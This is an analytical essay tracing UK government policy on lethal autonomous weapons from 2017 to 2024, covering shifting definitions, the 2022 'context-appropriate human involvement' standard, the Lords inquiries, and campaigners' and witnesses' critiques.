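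The committee compared the British definition with eight others that Sharkey had supplied, and found that none required a weapon to be as capable before calling it autonomous. The others dealt with how far humans supervise the weapon or choose its targets, while the British wording could imply "at least some level of sentience". In its report of April 2018 the committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the definition limited Britain's part in the Geneva talks, made international agreement harder, and could lead the country into an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

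The Lords AI committee recommended that the government convene a panel of military and AI experts and, within eight months, adopt a definition of autonomous weapons the same as or similar to "that used by the rest of the world". Article 36 welcomed this in its paper *Lords AI committee* and asked for the panel to include people who knew the international debate.

Other countries did not share a single definition. The American and Norwegian definitions would cover a Harpy. France's covered only systems with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and Italy's covered only systems that act on their own learning and rules and are entirely beyond human control. Both the French and Italian definitions would leave out most weapons then in use or near completion. The committee was right that only Britain's definition required understanding, but adopting France's would have changed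 much less than adopting the American one.

The ministry refused about two weeks later. In a written answer of 1 May, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, it said it had "no plans to change the definition" and that the Group in Geneva had yet to agree on one. The government repeated the refusal in its formal response in June. UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots* called the decision obstructive and said it appeared to contradict Lancaster's statement that the task was to get an internationally agreed definition.

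The two positions are compatible, since a government can keep its own definition while it negotiates a common one. But waiting for an agreement in Geneva was convenient for Britain, because none could be reached without its consent. Even without an agreed definition, ministers still relied on the British one to assure Parliament that the country had no autonomous weapons.

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, four weeks before the committee's deadline. Lord Browne of Ladyton wanted the government to hold an inquiry into autonomous weapons. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), Lord Henley, a business minister, replied that the government continued to engage across departments and internationally. "At this stage," he said, "I would not want to go much further than that."

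### The Human-Machine Teaming note

Article 36 saw officials' positions shift more than ministers'. In 2018 the ministry published *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), a paper on how soldiers and machines might work together, with a short annex on autonomy. Article 36 analysed the annex closely in *Shifting definitions*, written that July.

The ministry restated its definition but acknowledged that different groups use the word "autonomous" differently. In tactical and technical discussions, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In ethical and legal discussions, the word implies agency, which the ministry said no machine would have in the foreseeable future. Its own definition used the word in this second sense. The ministry suggested that autonomy is more useful as a relative idea, meaning how far a system can accomplish a given task. Planners would then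 balance AI operation against direct human control according to the risks and efficiencies involved.

Article 36 called this shift "subtle" and did not think the ministry had abandoned the old definition. It advised against rushing to write a new one, although in April it had welcomed the Lords committee's call for one. The group argued that opinion in Geneva was converging on human control as the central issue, so Britain would do better to specify what control people must keep when they identify targets and apply force at particular places and times. It also wanted other government departments to take part, because decisions about life and death raise moral questions beyond the military.

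Article 36 wanted a minimum level of human control that would hold for every attack. The annex made room for a discussion of human control, as the group said, but treating autonomy as relative did not lead naturally to that standard. If planners balance human and machine roles task by task, they can reduce human control wherever the risks look low or the gains look large.

Lancaster returned to the subject in November 2021, by then a member of the Lords. He defended the old definition as "quite far-sighted" because it took account of future developments. He also asked at what point, between targeting and operating a weapon, a human would intervene, a question close to the one Article 36 had asked in 2015. Baroness Goldie, the defence minister who replied, did not specify one. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021) records her saying that British forces did not use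 systems that employ lethal force "without context-appropriate human involvement".

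## The June 2022 policy: "context-appropriate human involvement"

Goldie gave Lancaster that answer seven months before the government published the policy behind it. The government's wording had changed since February 2021, when it was still telling UNA-UK that British weapons "will always be under human control". Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle quoted that promise to the Lords in November and was concerned that the language seemed to have gone backwards. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* reproduces the debate.

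UNA-UK also noticed that Goldie had said what British forces "do not use" without repeating that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. The charity's *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons* pointed out that the ministry might consider it appropriate, in some contexts, to have no human in the loop.

Jeremy Quin, the defence procurement minister, restored the missing assurance in a written answer of 26 January 2022, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. But he added that "when deploying autonomous weapon systems" Britain would always ensure "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle". He now distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which Britain would not develop, from autonomous ones, which it might deploy. Under the 2017 definition, ministers had been able to say that Britain had no autonomous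 weapons of any kind.

### What the main text allows

The Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, on 15 June 2022, alongside a wider Defence AI Strategy. The policy covers all military AI, from office software to missiles. It discusses weapons on one page of the main text and in the one-page Annex C.

The ministry wanted its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and compared AI to electricity. People who plan a large electrical system deal with safety as they design, build and operate it, rather than first debating whether electricity can be safe. The ministry proposed to treat AI similarly, and warned that early limits risked being arbitrary and soon out of date.

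That is the closest the ministry came in the document to explaining why it would not adopt a fixed standard like Article 36's, which it did not discuss. The argument is stronger against limits on technology than against limits on use. A rule that commanders must know where and for how long a weapon will search does not depend on the software, so it need not become outdated when the software improves.

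On the weapons page, the ministry declined to rule out AI in weapons but insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This wording describes weapons by what they do, regardless of whether they understand their commander, so it covers weapons such as the Harpy, which the 2017 definition left out. The wider coverage is probably the policy's main improvement, though it is useful only if the requirement for human involvement has some content.

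The ministry wrote that involvement "could mean" some form of real-time human supervision, but did not say whether the supervisor must approve each strike or at least be able to stop one. Alternatively, involvement could mean "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry did not list these parameters, which could include the area, the duration, the types of target and the number of strikes. Tight limits on them might satisfy much of what Article 36 wanted. But a commander who sent a weapon to look for lorries across a whole province for a week would also have set its parameters. Humanitarian law might well forbid that attack, but the ministry's phrase alone would not.

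Since 2013, ministers had called setting a weapon's parameters a form of human control, but only when explaining a few defensive weapons. The 2022 policy allows this form of control for any weapon that selects and attacks targets.

The ministry would not require human supervision in every case. It believed it could exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without supervision, and that requiring it might be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". Its one example was a ship's defensive system, which may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The example does not show how the ministry would treat a slower, offensive weapon whose operator had time to supervise it.

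On the same page, the ministry cautioned that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and made teams of humans and machines its default. It thought AI could often provide speed and accuracy without taking over "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

The ministry would decide the degree of autonomy and the type of human control "on a case-by-case basis". It noted that every new weapon undergoes a legal review and said it would determine the necessary human involvement "similarly systematically". It did not say who would make these decisions or what criteria they would use.

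The companion strategy has a five-step scale of autonomy, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. The scale runs from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", where a system makes independent decisions within goals that humans define. The policy statement has no rule on which steps are acceptable for weapons or what a human must do at each.

### What Annex C opposes

Annex C covers lethal autonomous weapons. In it, the ministry warned that AI might produce weapons that choose and strike targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It called this "not acceptable" and repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

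The ministry no longer defined "fully autonomous", but the dash suggests that it meant a weapon without context-appropriate human involvement. If so, the assurance has become circular, because a weapon would not count as fully autonomous whenever the ministry judged its human involvement appropriate.

The policy's next paragraph is firmer. The ministry opposed creating or using any systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and said that using them could not satisfy humanitarian law. In its 2011 doctrine note, it had said that an attack no human approved could be "entirely legal", so it had apparently moved towards the campaigners' view that lawfulness depends on people. But it may not have moved far, because the drone in that note had orders to look for a particular type of target. Whoever gave those orders had set a parameter, which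 might count as human involvement under the 2022 policy.

The document's statements of the standard include "meaningful" only once, in the phrase "meaningful and context-appropriate". The ministry used "context-appropriate human involvement" without it twice in the main text and once in Annex C. Read literally, the longer version sets two conditions, so a commander's role could suit the context and still be too slight to meet the standard. But ministers used the two versions interchangeably, and in 2024, according to the Church Times, a defence minister presented meaningful human control as a consequence of context-appropriate involvement.

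Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. The policy's phrase "throughout their lifecycle" also covers design, testing, purchase, training and deployment. This wider scope is sensible, because a commander cannot correct a badly trained target-recognition system in the middle of a battle. If "throughout" means at every stage, it must include the attack. But setting parameters counts as involvement, so human involvement in the attack may end before the weapon finds a target.

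In the rest of the annex, the ministry argued that global governance would be difficult, partly because states would struggle to agree on definitions of full or partial autonomy. It preferred "norms of use and positive obligations" showing how forces could use autonomy lawfully. It also wanted states to identify the characteristics that would make a system inherently unable to comply with the law, but it did not propose a treaty.

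### What happened to "control"

The ministry still required human control. Annex A contains five ethical principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's lifecycle. The ministry added that the level of control would vary but that the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes was "essential". The person formally responsible for a system should not accept it unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks".

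That last sentence is more demanding than anything on the weapons page, because it gives a named person a reason to refuse a system. But it still relies on a judgement about proportion, sets no minimum, and applies equally to weapons and to software for ordering spare parts.

In its commitments on weapons, the ministry used "involvement" as the broader term, which included supervision and control through parameters. A critic could prove a breach of the old promise by showing that a weapon was not under human control. To prove a breach of the new one, a critic would have to show that the human role was inappropriate for that weapon in that context, and the ministry would be the judge of both. The old promise was vague too, as Burt's and Astor's explanations had made clear, but read literally it committed the government to more than ministers were willing to deliver. The new wording more candidly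 describes what ministers had meant since 2013.

### The ethics panel and its limits

The ministry drew up the principles over about 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. In its *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the centre said that the two had engaged more than 100 stakeholders and thought it crucial to include critics of defence. They also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members included the critic Richard Moyes of Article 36.

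Annex B lists 15 panel members. Five were senior ministry or military figures, including the chair, Laurence Lee, the ministry's second most senior civil servant. The others included academics in law, ethics and computer science, an engineer from BAE Systems and the managing director of an analytics company. Moyes was the only member from a campaign group. The panel had no power to make decisions. The Ministry of Defence (2020) wrote its terms of reference, which allowed outside members to talk publicly about military AI in general terms but not to disclose the panel's discussions.

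According to Annex B, the panel had "served a key role" in crafting the principles but had "not been involved in the creation of policy related to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". Moyes's membership therefore doesn't show that he or Article 36 endorsed "context-appropriate human involvement".

The panel discussed related wording at its first meeting, on 1 March 2021, when an official asked whether the draft's language about "context-specific levels of human control" would "dilute the message" of a principle on accountability. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that officials already thought of control as varying with context and had seen a possible drawback. Moyes wanted accountability and control separated. The minutes also record a suggestion that "Meaningful Control" was complex enough to deserve its own principle. Merel Ekelhof, an expert on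 military AI who attended in a personal capacity, agreed that there should be two principles but doubted that control was relevant beyond weapons, since people delegate control to many other tools.

Moyes also asked the ministry to clarify which parts of the principles referred to weapons and which to AI in general. During the discussion of understanding, he asked it to say more about what "context-specific levels" would look like in different uses. At the second meeting, later that month, members discussed whether the references to human control needed elaboration, according to Ministry of Defence minutes. The published version kept control within the principle on responsibility.

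In October 2021, when the Ministry of Defence expected to publish the policy within weeks, officials agreed to review the draft's content on lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry blacked out part of the preceding discussion in the released minutes, so it is unclear whether members of its AI ethics advisory panel had wanted more of that content or less. Three weeks after publication, the panel discussed what the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) calls "the subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate human involvement. Members noted that "bounded autonomy" would help manage concerns about systems that adapt. One considered the British position on autonomous weapons too cautious to be world-leading. Moyes argued that setting norms would give industry more certainty and could bring Britain a geopolitical advantage.

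Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher on the panel, later told a Lords committee that members had so far only given feedback on drafts. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) quotes her as hoping for other bodies with "a stick, so to speak", that could veto or review operations. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that Moyes was still attending in December 2025. The ministry replaced the panel in 2026.

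### The campaign's response

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign responded on the day of publication in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (Moyes, 2022), and were more positive than one might expect. They thought it significant that the government still recognised a line that machines should not cross, and welcomed its acceptance that ethics as well as law should determine where that line lies. They were glad that the government had dropped the "sci-fi-esque" definition about understanding a commander's intent, because it had drawn attention away from weapons close to production and towards machines far in the future. They also noted the assurance that human authority, responsibility and accountability would always be present when British forces used such weapons.

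Their main objection was that nobody could tell how to assess context-appropriate human involvement. They wrote that it "could mean almost anything" and that the military was telling the public to "leave it to us". They connected this to how the government had made the policy, without public consultation or any attempt at a national conversation.

In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, Quin (2022) had told Parliament that day that the ministry had "engaged extensively" with civil society. Both accounts can be true. The ministry had consulted experts it chose. But it had acknowledged, in reply to a freedom of information request from UNA-UK, that it had held no formal public consultation on the ethics of military AI since 2019.

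The campaigners then listed requirements that the government had not mentioned. They said there was wide international recognition that people must control how long an autonomous weapon operates and over what area, because otherwise they cannot judge its likely effects. Users must also understand its target profiles, including what else might trigger an attack by mistake, which is particularly difficult with machine learning.

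Annex A partly addresses this. Under the principle of understanding, the ministry wrote that staff must have an "appropriate, context-specific" understanding of their systems. This "may" require them to know a system's correct environment and the situations in which they should not use it. The ministry accepted that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain and wanted to be able to audit either the systems or their outputs. But "may" does not oblige anyone to know a target profile, and an audit of outputs could show that a system usually hits tanks without revealing which features it uses to identify a tank.

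The campaigners also found no position on whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to reject weapons that do this. The ministry's first principle requires humans affected by AI, including "targets of military action", to be treated with respect, but the ministry did not explain what that means when a weapon is about to kill someone.

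On international law, the campaigners complained that the government spent a paragraph on the difficulty of global governance but refused to suggest new rules. They also objected that it chose the CCW as its main forum without mentioning that most states there wanted new law or that the forum was deadlocked. They saw one advantage in the policy's vagueness, since little in it would prevent Britain from joining a treaty process led by others.

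Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) was harsher. The group called the ministry's approach "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" and suspected that the ministry would now answer any challenge by pointing to its ethics policy.

### The answers to Parliament

Members of the Lords submitted nine written questions about the policy that summer. The Bishop of Oxford asked when human supervision would be a constraint, and whether the government could assure him that weapons would remain under human supervision at the point of any decision to take a life. Goldie did not give that assurance in her answer of 4 August, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. She repeated the two forms of involvement and the missile example, and said that the ministry must always establish human responsibility and clearly state the "nature and limitations" of human control.

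The bishop also asked what assessment the government had made of the ethical problems of weapons that target humans. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), Goldie replied that the government was "very aware" of the concerns, but she did not mention any assessment. She proposed that states compile good practice for each stage of a weapon's lifecycle, and described the aim as "meaningful and context-appropriate levels of human control". In this answer about international norms, she used "control" where the policy used "involvement".

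In his third question, the bishop asked whether Britain would support a treaty that banned weapons without context-appropriate human involvement and regulated the rest to ensure meaningful human control. He had taken the proposed ban from the government's own policy. Goldie refused, saying that humanitarian law was already robust and that, without agreed definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" and could harm legitimate research.

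UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots* examined the nine answers in detail. The campaign called the point about undefined systems a mischaracterisation, because the purpose of negotiations would be to define them. This seems right, and the objection also seems inconsistent with the ministry's own policy, which declares a class of weapons unacceptable without defining it. The campaign was less convincing when it called the government inconsistent for wanting new legislation on autonomous ships to help innovation, because a law that removes regulatory hurdles for ships may well help their makers in a way that a ban on certain weapons may not.

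UNA-UK's analysis was more sympathetic about parameters. It agreed that people can exercise meaningful human control by limiting the time, area and types of target, as well as by supervising, and it counted missile defences among the systems that can be controlled this way. "The crucial issue is where these lines are drawn," it wrote. This disagreement was narrower than the one in 2013, when Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some parameters. UNA-UK accepted that a parliamentary answer could not contain all the detail, and advised parliamentarians to ask about specific cases rather than for more detail in general.

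Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that criticised the old definition, asked how the government would elaborate "context appropriate human involvement" so that officers would have operational guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. According to Parallel Parliament, Goldie answered on 20 September that officials and military colleagues were "currently exploring processes" for delivering the policy, and that this would include "further elaboration of the concept". She gave no date and did not promise to publish the result.

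For particular weapons, Goldie referred Clement-Jones to the legal reviews that the treaty article requires. Serving military lawyers carry these out, and she said their assessments feed into "usage instructions and authorities" for each system. This was the most concrete part of the reply, since such instructions could well contain the limits on area and duration that campaigners wanted. UNA-UK welcomed the description of the procedure but objected that the reviews are not transparent. Article 36 had pointed out in 2013 that reviewers can only check for the right kind of human involvement if somebody has told them what it is, and Goldie had just said that officials were still working on this.

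In a later question that closely followed UNA-UK's advice, a parliamentarian asked whether users must understand a weapon's effects in each specific context for its use to be acceptable. According to Parallel Parliament, the ministry replied that it trains commanders and operators to understand "the appropriate parameters of use" for their domain and operating context. It did not answer yes or no. A yes would have committed the ministry to part of Article 36's information requirement.

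Ministers' answers in 2023 added little to the policy. In February, an MP asked Alex Chalk, then the procurement minister, about a Council of Europe resolution on autonomous weapons. Chalk replied that existing law was appropriate and that Britain favoured "agreed norms and rules of the road", according to Parallel Parliament. Later that year, the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked Chalk's successor, James Cartlidge, to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control" and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported in *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* that Cartlidge replied with the June 2022 wording. Agreeing with Villiers would have contradicted the policy, which allows weapons to operate unsupervised within parameters.

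Article 36 tried to give the phrase some content in April 2023. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to the group, wrote that it would consider the elements of the government's standard "similar in content" to meaningful human control. This is a surprising concession from a group whose director had said that the phrase could mean almost anything. But Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, was asking the government to clarify those elements, and attached a list of questions that Article 36 had first published in 2019. Among other things, she asked whether the government would accept:

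- a weapon that identifies people as targets from biometric data, or by perceived race, gender or age;
- a weapon whose target profile can change after activation without a human certifying the change;
- a user who knows what a weapon is meant to hit, but not which physical features it will actually recognise, or what else it might attack.

Minor also asked whether it was reasonable to require limits on area and duration, a short enough gap between the human's legal judgement and the strike, and a number of strikes per attack set by the users. None of these limits would require a person to approve every target. The government could have accepted them all and kept its missile defences, and its standard would then have included requirements that a weapon could fail to meet.

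The operational guidance was slow to arrive. In August 2023, 14 months after the policy came out, Drone Wars UK found no sign of guidance or a framework for applying the ethical principles. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that in January 2024 a senior official told the panel that the ministry had spent the past year developing a framework.

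## The Lords inquiry of 2023 and the government's reply

While the ministry was developing that framework, a second House of Lords committee was examining its policy on AI in weapons. Lord Clement-Jones had suggested the inquiry, and Lord Lisvane chaired it. The members included two former defence ministers and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff. Over ten months they heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The government's reply to their report, in February 2024, is the fullest explanation it has given of its position.

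### Whether to define the weapons

In March 2023 Lord Lisvane opened the hearings of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee by asking how to define an autonomous weapon. Lubell, a law professor at Essex, doubted that anyone should define the term. He said that many definitions would cover radar-homing missiles that forces had used since the 1980s. They also stressed autonomy when he thought the AI mattered more, and treated autonomy as a property of a whole weapon when it usually belongs to one function. He also said that the technology would soon make any fixed definition outdated. Lubell preferred to clarify how much human involvement the law requires and apply that requirement to every weapon.

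Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, added that a narrow definition could miss software that identifies a target and passes it to an ordinary fighter jet. These are better arguments for doing without a definition than the one the government later relied on. Lubell accepted, though, that a treaty on a category of weapons would have to define the category.

Hinds, the Red Cross lawyer, wanted a broad definition covering any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It would include the air defences on warships and even mines. Hinds saw no problem with that, because the Red Cross would ban only weapons too unpredictable for people to control and weapons that target people. The rest would face limits on duration, location and type of target, so Britain could adopt a wide definition and keep its missile defences.

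Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, also urged a common definition and recommended the American one, though it called that definition imperfect. Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, wanted Britain to move closer to the American and Red Cross definitions. He warned against relying on the term "fully autonomous", because giving AI control of only some of a weapon's functions might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

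### What witnesses made of "context-appropriate"

Enemark was fairly hopeful about the British formula. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June that the concept might "get some traction", but that nobody had yet worked through what it meant. In his written evidence he agreed with the ministry that the level of control could vary, since different weapons in different situations might need different arrangements. But he denied that just any human involvement would be enough, and proposed five signs that human control is meaningful:

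- it covers the critical functions, meaning the selection and engagement of targets;
- people can exercise it in time to prevent or limit a mistake;
- it does not depend on excessive trust in the AI;
- it allows blame for wrongdoing to fall fairly on someone;
- the weapon's design builds it in.

Enemark's fourth sign would rule out a commander who had agreed to take the blame but could neither understand what the AI was doing nor intervene. His list also shows that a standard can let arrangements vary with context while still requiring them to achieve the same things. He asked the government to write a specific concept of meaningful human control into its defence AI policy.

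Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who also worked with the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign, thought "context-appropriate" too vague and preferred "meaningful human control". She objected that the British phrase did not specify which contexts counted, who decided what was appropriate, how they measured it or how anyone could verify it. A context can also change in an instant, for example when a person stops being a lawful target. Yusef attributed some of the vagueness to the ministry's attempt to cover everything from personnel management to weapons in one policy.

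She also distinguished human decisions from human oversight. People choose and label the data that train a weapon's software, and they set the threshold at which it treats an object as a target. People therefore make decisions at every stage of an AI weapon's life, but this doesn't mean that anyone oversees what it does in an attack.

Laura Nolan, a software engineer who also worked with the campaign, doubted that supervision was a remedy. She said people are extremely poor at supervising machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. They also tend to trust a machine's output too much, which researchers call automation bias. Nolan admitted that she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT. She wanted limits on a weapon's area, duration and target profiles, and wanted people to stay actively engaged wherever possible. Her evidence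 partly supports the ministry's view that real-time supervision is not always the best form of control, but it also strengthens the case for limits on a weapon's parameters.

Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, was losing patience. "The committee wants to make progress and the witnesses want to add complexity," he said. Although he worried about too much restraint, he suggested proceeding with caution on two conditions: no weapon should enter service if people could not understand or predict what it would do autonomously, and every weapon should remain under "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, which he conceded needed further definition.

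Nolan and Yusef both said that the campaign did not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and Nolan exempted missile defences. But she cautioned against drawing too many lessons from such systems, because their operators are beside the weapon and "can look out the window". A weapon that roams and chooses its own targets is much harder to understand. Her warning was useful because ministers nearly always explained their policy with the example of a ship's gun.

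### The minister's explanation

James Cartlidge, the defence procurement minister, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 7 September that "context-appropriate human involvement" was probably one of the most important phrases it would discuss. He illustrated it with Phalanx, a gun that operates only if somebody switches it on because the commanding officer believes its use is right in the circumstances. Cartlidge said that if the gun "could just choose to come on and engage", it would be a fully autonomous weapon.

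That standard is so low that a Harpy would meet it, since somebody has to launch the drone. So would an anti-tank mine, another example Cartlidge gave of a weapon that acts with no direct human interaction once soldiers have laid it. Paul Lincoln, the senior official who now chaired the ministry's ethics panel, gave a fuller account, saying that people had programmed Phalanx with specific scenarios and that a fully autonomous weapon would be one for which no human was accountable. But a government can make someone accountable for any weapon by naming a responsible officer, which is why Enemark had insisted that the blame must be fair.

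Lord Fairfax of Cameron tested the phrase with a hypothetical attack on Britain by a huge swarm of small drones. In his scenario, a person releases a defensive swarm, whose drones then decide for themselves how to engage the attackers. Fairfax asked whether the order to release them would be enough human involvement. Cartlidge replied that with tightly drawn parameters the swarm would "arguably" be compatible with the policy, provided it was not fully autonomous. Fairfax said that his drones were fully autonomous once released. Lincoln then referred again to the drones' design parameters, and to the Patriot missiles defending Ukraine.

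Neither of them said whether the release order was enough or how tight the parameters had to be. Fairfax had given them an easy case, in which machines defended the country against other machines. If the policy was unclear in that case, it is hard to see how an officer could get a clear answer from it about an attack near civilians.

Cartlidge was more open to a definition than the government was in its later reply. He said the difficulty lay more in the unintended consequences of a "very rigid definition" than in defining autonomous weapons. He read out the American definition, which Britain and the United States had cited in a joint submission to the UN that year, and called it helpful. Lincoln thought a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing", and that part of the debate was about what people wanted to use it for.

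Houghton asked for some flexibility in the rules so that Britain would not lose its advantages through fear of the technology. Cartlidge agreed that the country must not restrain its own ability to exploit AI within international law. Lincoln described one restraint that could have practical effect. If self-learning substantially changed what a weapon did, the weapon would have to go through legal review again.

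### What the committee recommended

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023 and asked the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". A fully autonomous weapon would be one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in such functions. The ministry had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date, but the members pointed out that other states had written flexible ones.

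Their definition of "fully" would have made it harder for ministers to keep saying that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Phalanx in automatic mode selects and engages its targets, so it would have met the definition if shooting down a missile counts as "lethal force". Under Cartlidge's explanation, it was not fully autonomous because a sailor had switched it on.

The committee was closer to the government on control. It accepted that the necessary human involvement would vary with the weapon's design, the mission and the place of use, according to UK Parliament's summary of the report. The members also recognised that a minimum level was difficult to set because it depended on factors such as the operator's training and how long the weapon ran, but they still wanted the ministry to set one. They recommended human control at every stage of a weapon's lifecycle, and considered it particularly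 important when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

In another recommendation, the committee used Article 36's phrase, writing that the government "must commit to integrating meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deployed, so that people could clearly assign accountability for its use. The committee also called for swift agreement on an international instrument prohibiting weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law.

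The recommendation on meaningful human control did not list what such control had to include, and it did not mention individual attacks. The government could therefore accept the phrase without accepting Article 36's requirements.

Drone Wars UK thought the report was better than the committee's membership had led it to expect. The group complained that the members came entirely from the core of the political and military establishment, and that some had struggled with the technical concepts. It thought they were never likely to oppose new AI weapons, and that much of the report set out how to introduce them. But the group considered the finding on human control perhaps the most important in the report, and thought campaigners would welcome it. It also predicted that the members' standing would make their recommendations hard to sidestep.

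### Why the government refused a definition

The government replied on 21 February 2024. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, the Ministry of Defence (2024) said that it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". It gave its reasons in the next three paragraphs of the response.

In its reply, the ministry said its priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats" while respecting humanitarian law and its own ethical principles. It argued that existing law already prohibited the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. It objected to a definition on political grounds, because many people in the debate held that any official definition "should serve as the starting point for a new legal instrument" prohibiting certain systems. The ministry called this a threat to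 British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine.

This reason is hard to reconcile with ministers' earlier statements. Lancaster had argued in 2017 that a ban was inappropriate because states had not agreed on a definition, and Goldie had made a similar objection to a treaty in 2022. The government was now refusing to adopt a definition because one might lead to a ban. Together, the two arguments rule out both a definition and a ban.

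The ministry had some reason to fear a ban, since campaigners wanted a treaty and an official British definition would have helped them. But the United States had used its own definition since 2012 without being drawn into a ban, and Britain could decline to sign any treaty it disliked. The ministry's claim about existing law also weakens its case. If the law already forbids the irresponsible weapons, a treaty that banned only those would place no new limits on Britain. The ministry must have expected a treaty to go further and cover weapons it considered lawful.

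The ministry said the committee's definitions described what a weapon could do at one point in its lifecycle, regardless of the controls people applied. A ban based on them could therefore cover a weapon whose users never let it act autonomously, simply "because of underlying system potential". The ministry also denied that a definition alone could settle whether a weapon was lawful.

This is a good argument against a ban that depends only on a weapon's capabilities. It is weaker against a definition because, as Hinds had explained, a government can define a category without banning everything in it. It does not count against Article 36's standard, which concerns how people use a weapon. Article 36 had argued in 2017 that states should decide what human control is necessary before trying to define machine autonomy.

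In the third paragraph, the ministry wrote that adversaries had made no commitments like Britain's and would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to hold back legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. It argued that Britain therefore needed the freedom to develop "legal and responsible defensive capabilities".

This worry was credible in 2024, but it applies to almost any law of war. Britain accepts humanitarian law even though some of its enemies break it. Yusef had told the committee that states make such laws to set a standard, without expecting everyone to meet it, and that nobody can accuse a state of breaking a law that does not exist. Enemark had added that caution can itself be a military advantage if it prevents a weapon from killing its own side. Russia's conduct also casts some doubt on the ministry's account. Lord Browne of Ladyton had put it to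 Cartlidge that Russia was using the consensus rule in Geneva as an effective veto, which would be strange if a treaty mainly served Russian interests. The ministry could answer that Russia would welcome a treaty that bound others but that Russia itself ignored or never joined.

The government rejected the call for a swift international instrument on similar grounds. It described humanitarian law as "effective, proven and technology-agnostic" and wanted to continue discussions in the Geneva group.

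Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* called the fear of a treaty the "real reason" for the refusal. The ministry had hardly hidden this fear, since the group was quoting from its reply. Drone Wars UK also scorned the reference to Ukraine, which it took to mean that adopting a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian attack. The ministry probably meant that a treaty could deprive Britain of useful weapons during a dangerous period. That argument is more sensible, but it still assumes that the definition would lead to the treaty.

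The group found little new in the reply and called it "a public relations document". It welcomed the promise of detailed guidance on the ethical principles and the admission that weapons reviews would have to adapt to AI. But it thought the ministry listened mainly to experts and allies who already shared the ministry's views. It also objected to the promise to hold irresponsible users of military AI to account, because the reply listed Israel as a partner while news reports described Israeli forces using AI to find targets in Gaza. The group was right about the overall direction of policy, but it did not discuss the change of wording that mattered most to the argument over human control.

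### What "context-appropriate" and "human involvement" mean

The ministry explained its two terms more fully in the reply than it had in 2022. It wrote that "context-appropriate" was necessary because defence had so many possible uses for AI. "The type and timing of human involvement" would depend on factors including the purpose, the physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks of the system's own behaviour and the applicable regulations. For example, a system would have more autonomy at sea than in a city.

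This answers part of Yusef's complaint, since it lists what officials should consider, but it leaves open how much each factor should count and who makes the final judgement. The aim was to tailor human involvement to "military, safety, legal and ethical objectives". Because military objectives are included, a commander's need for speed could justify a smaller human role. The ministry allowed the controls to vary but called the requirement that a weapon's effects be lawful and ethical "immutable". Article 36's requirement, by contrast, concerns the part a person plays in producing those effects.

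The ministry added that "human involvement" occurs wherever in a system's lifecycle qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour and effects. Some of these people would be far from the battlefield. In a later paragraph, the ministry divided the controls into those before use (testing and training), during use (targeting procedures, setting parameters and monitoring performance) and after use (investigations and system updates).

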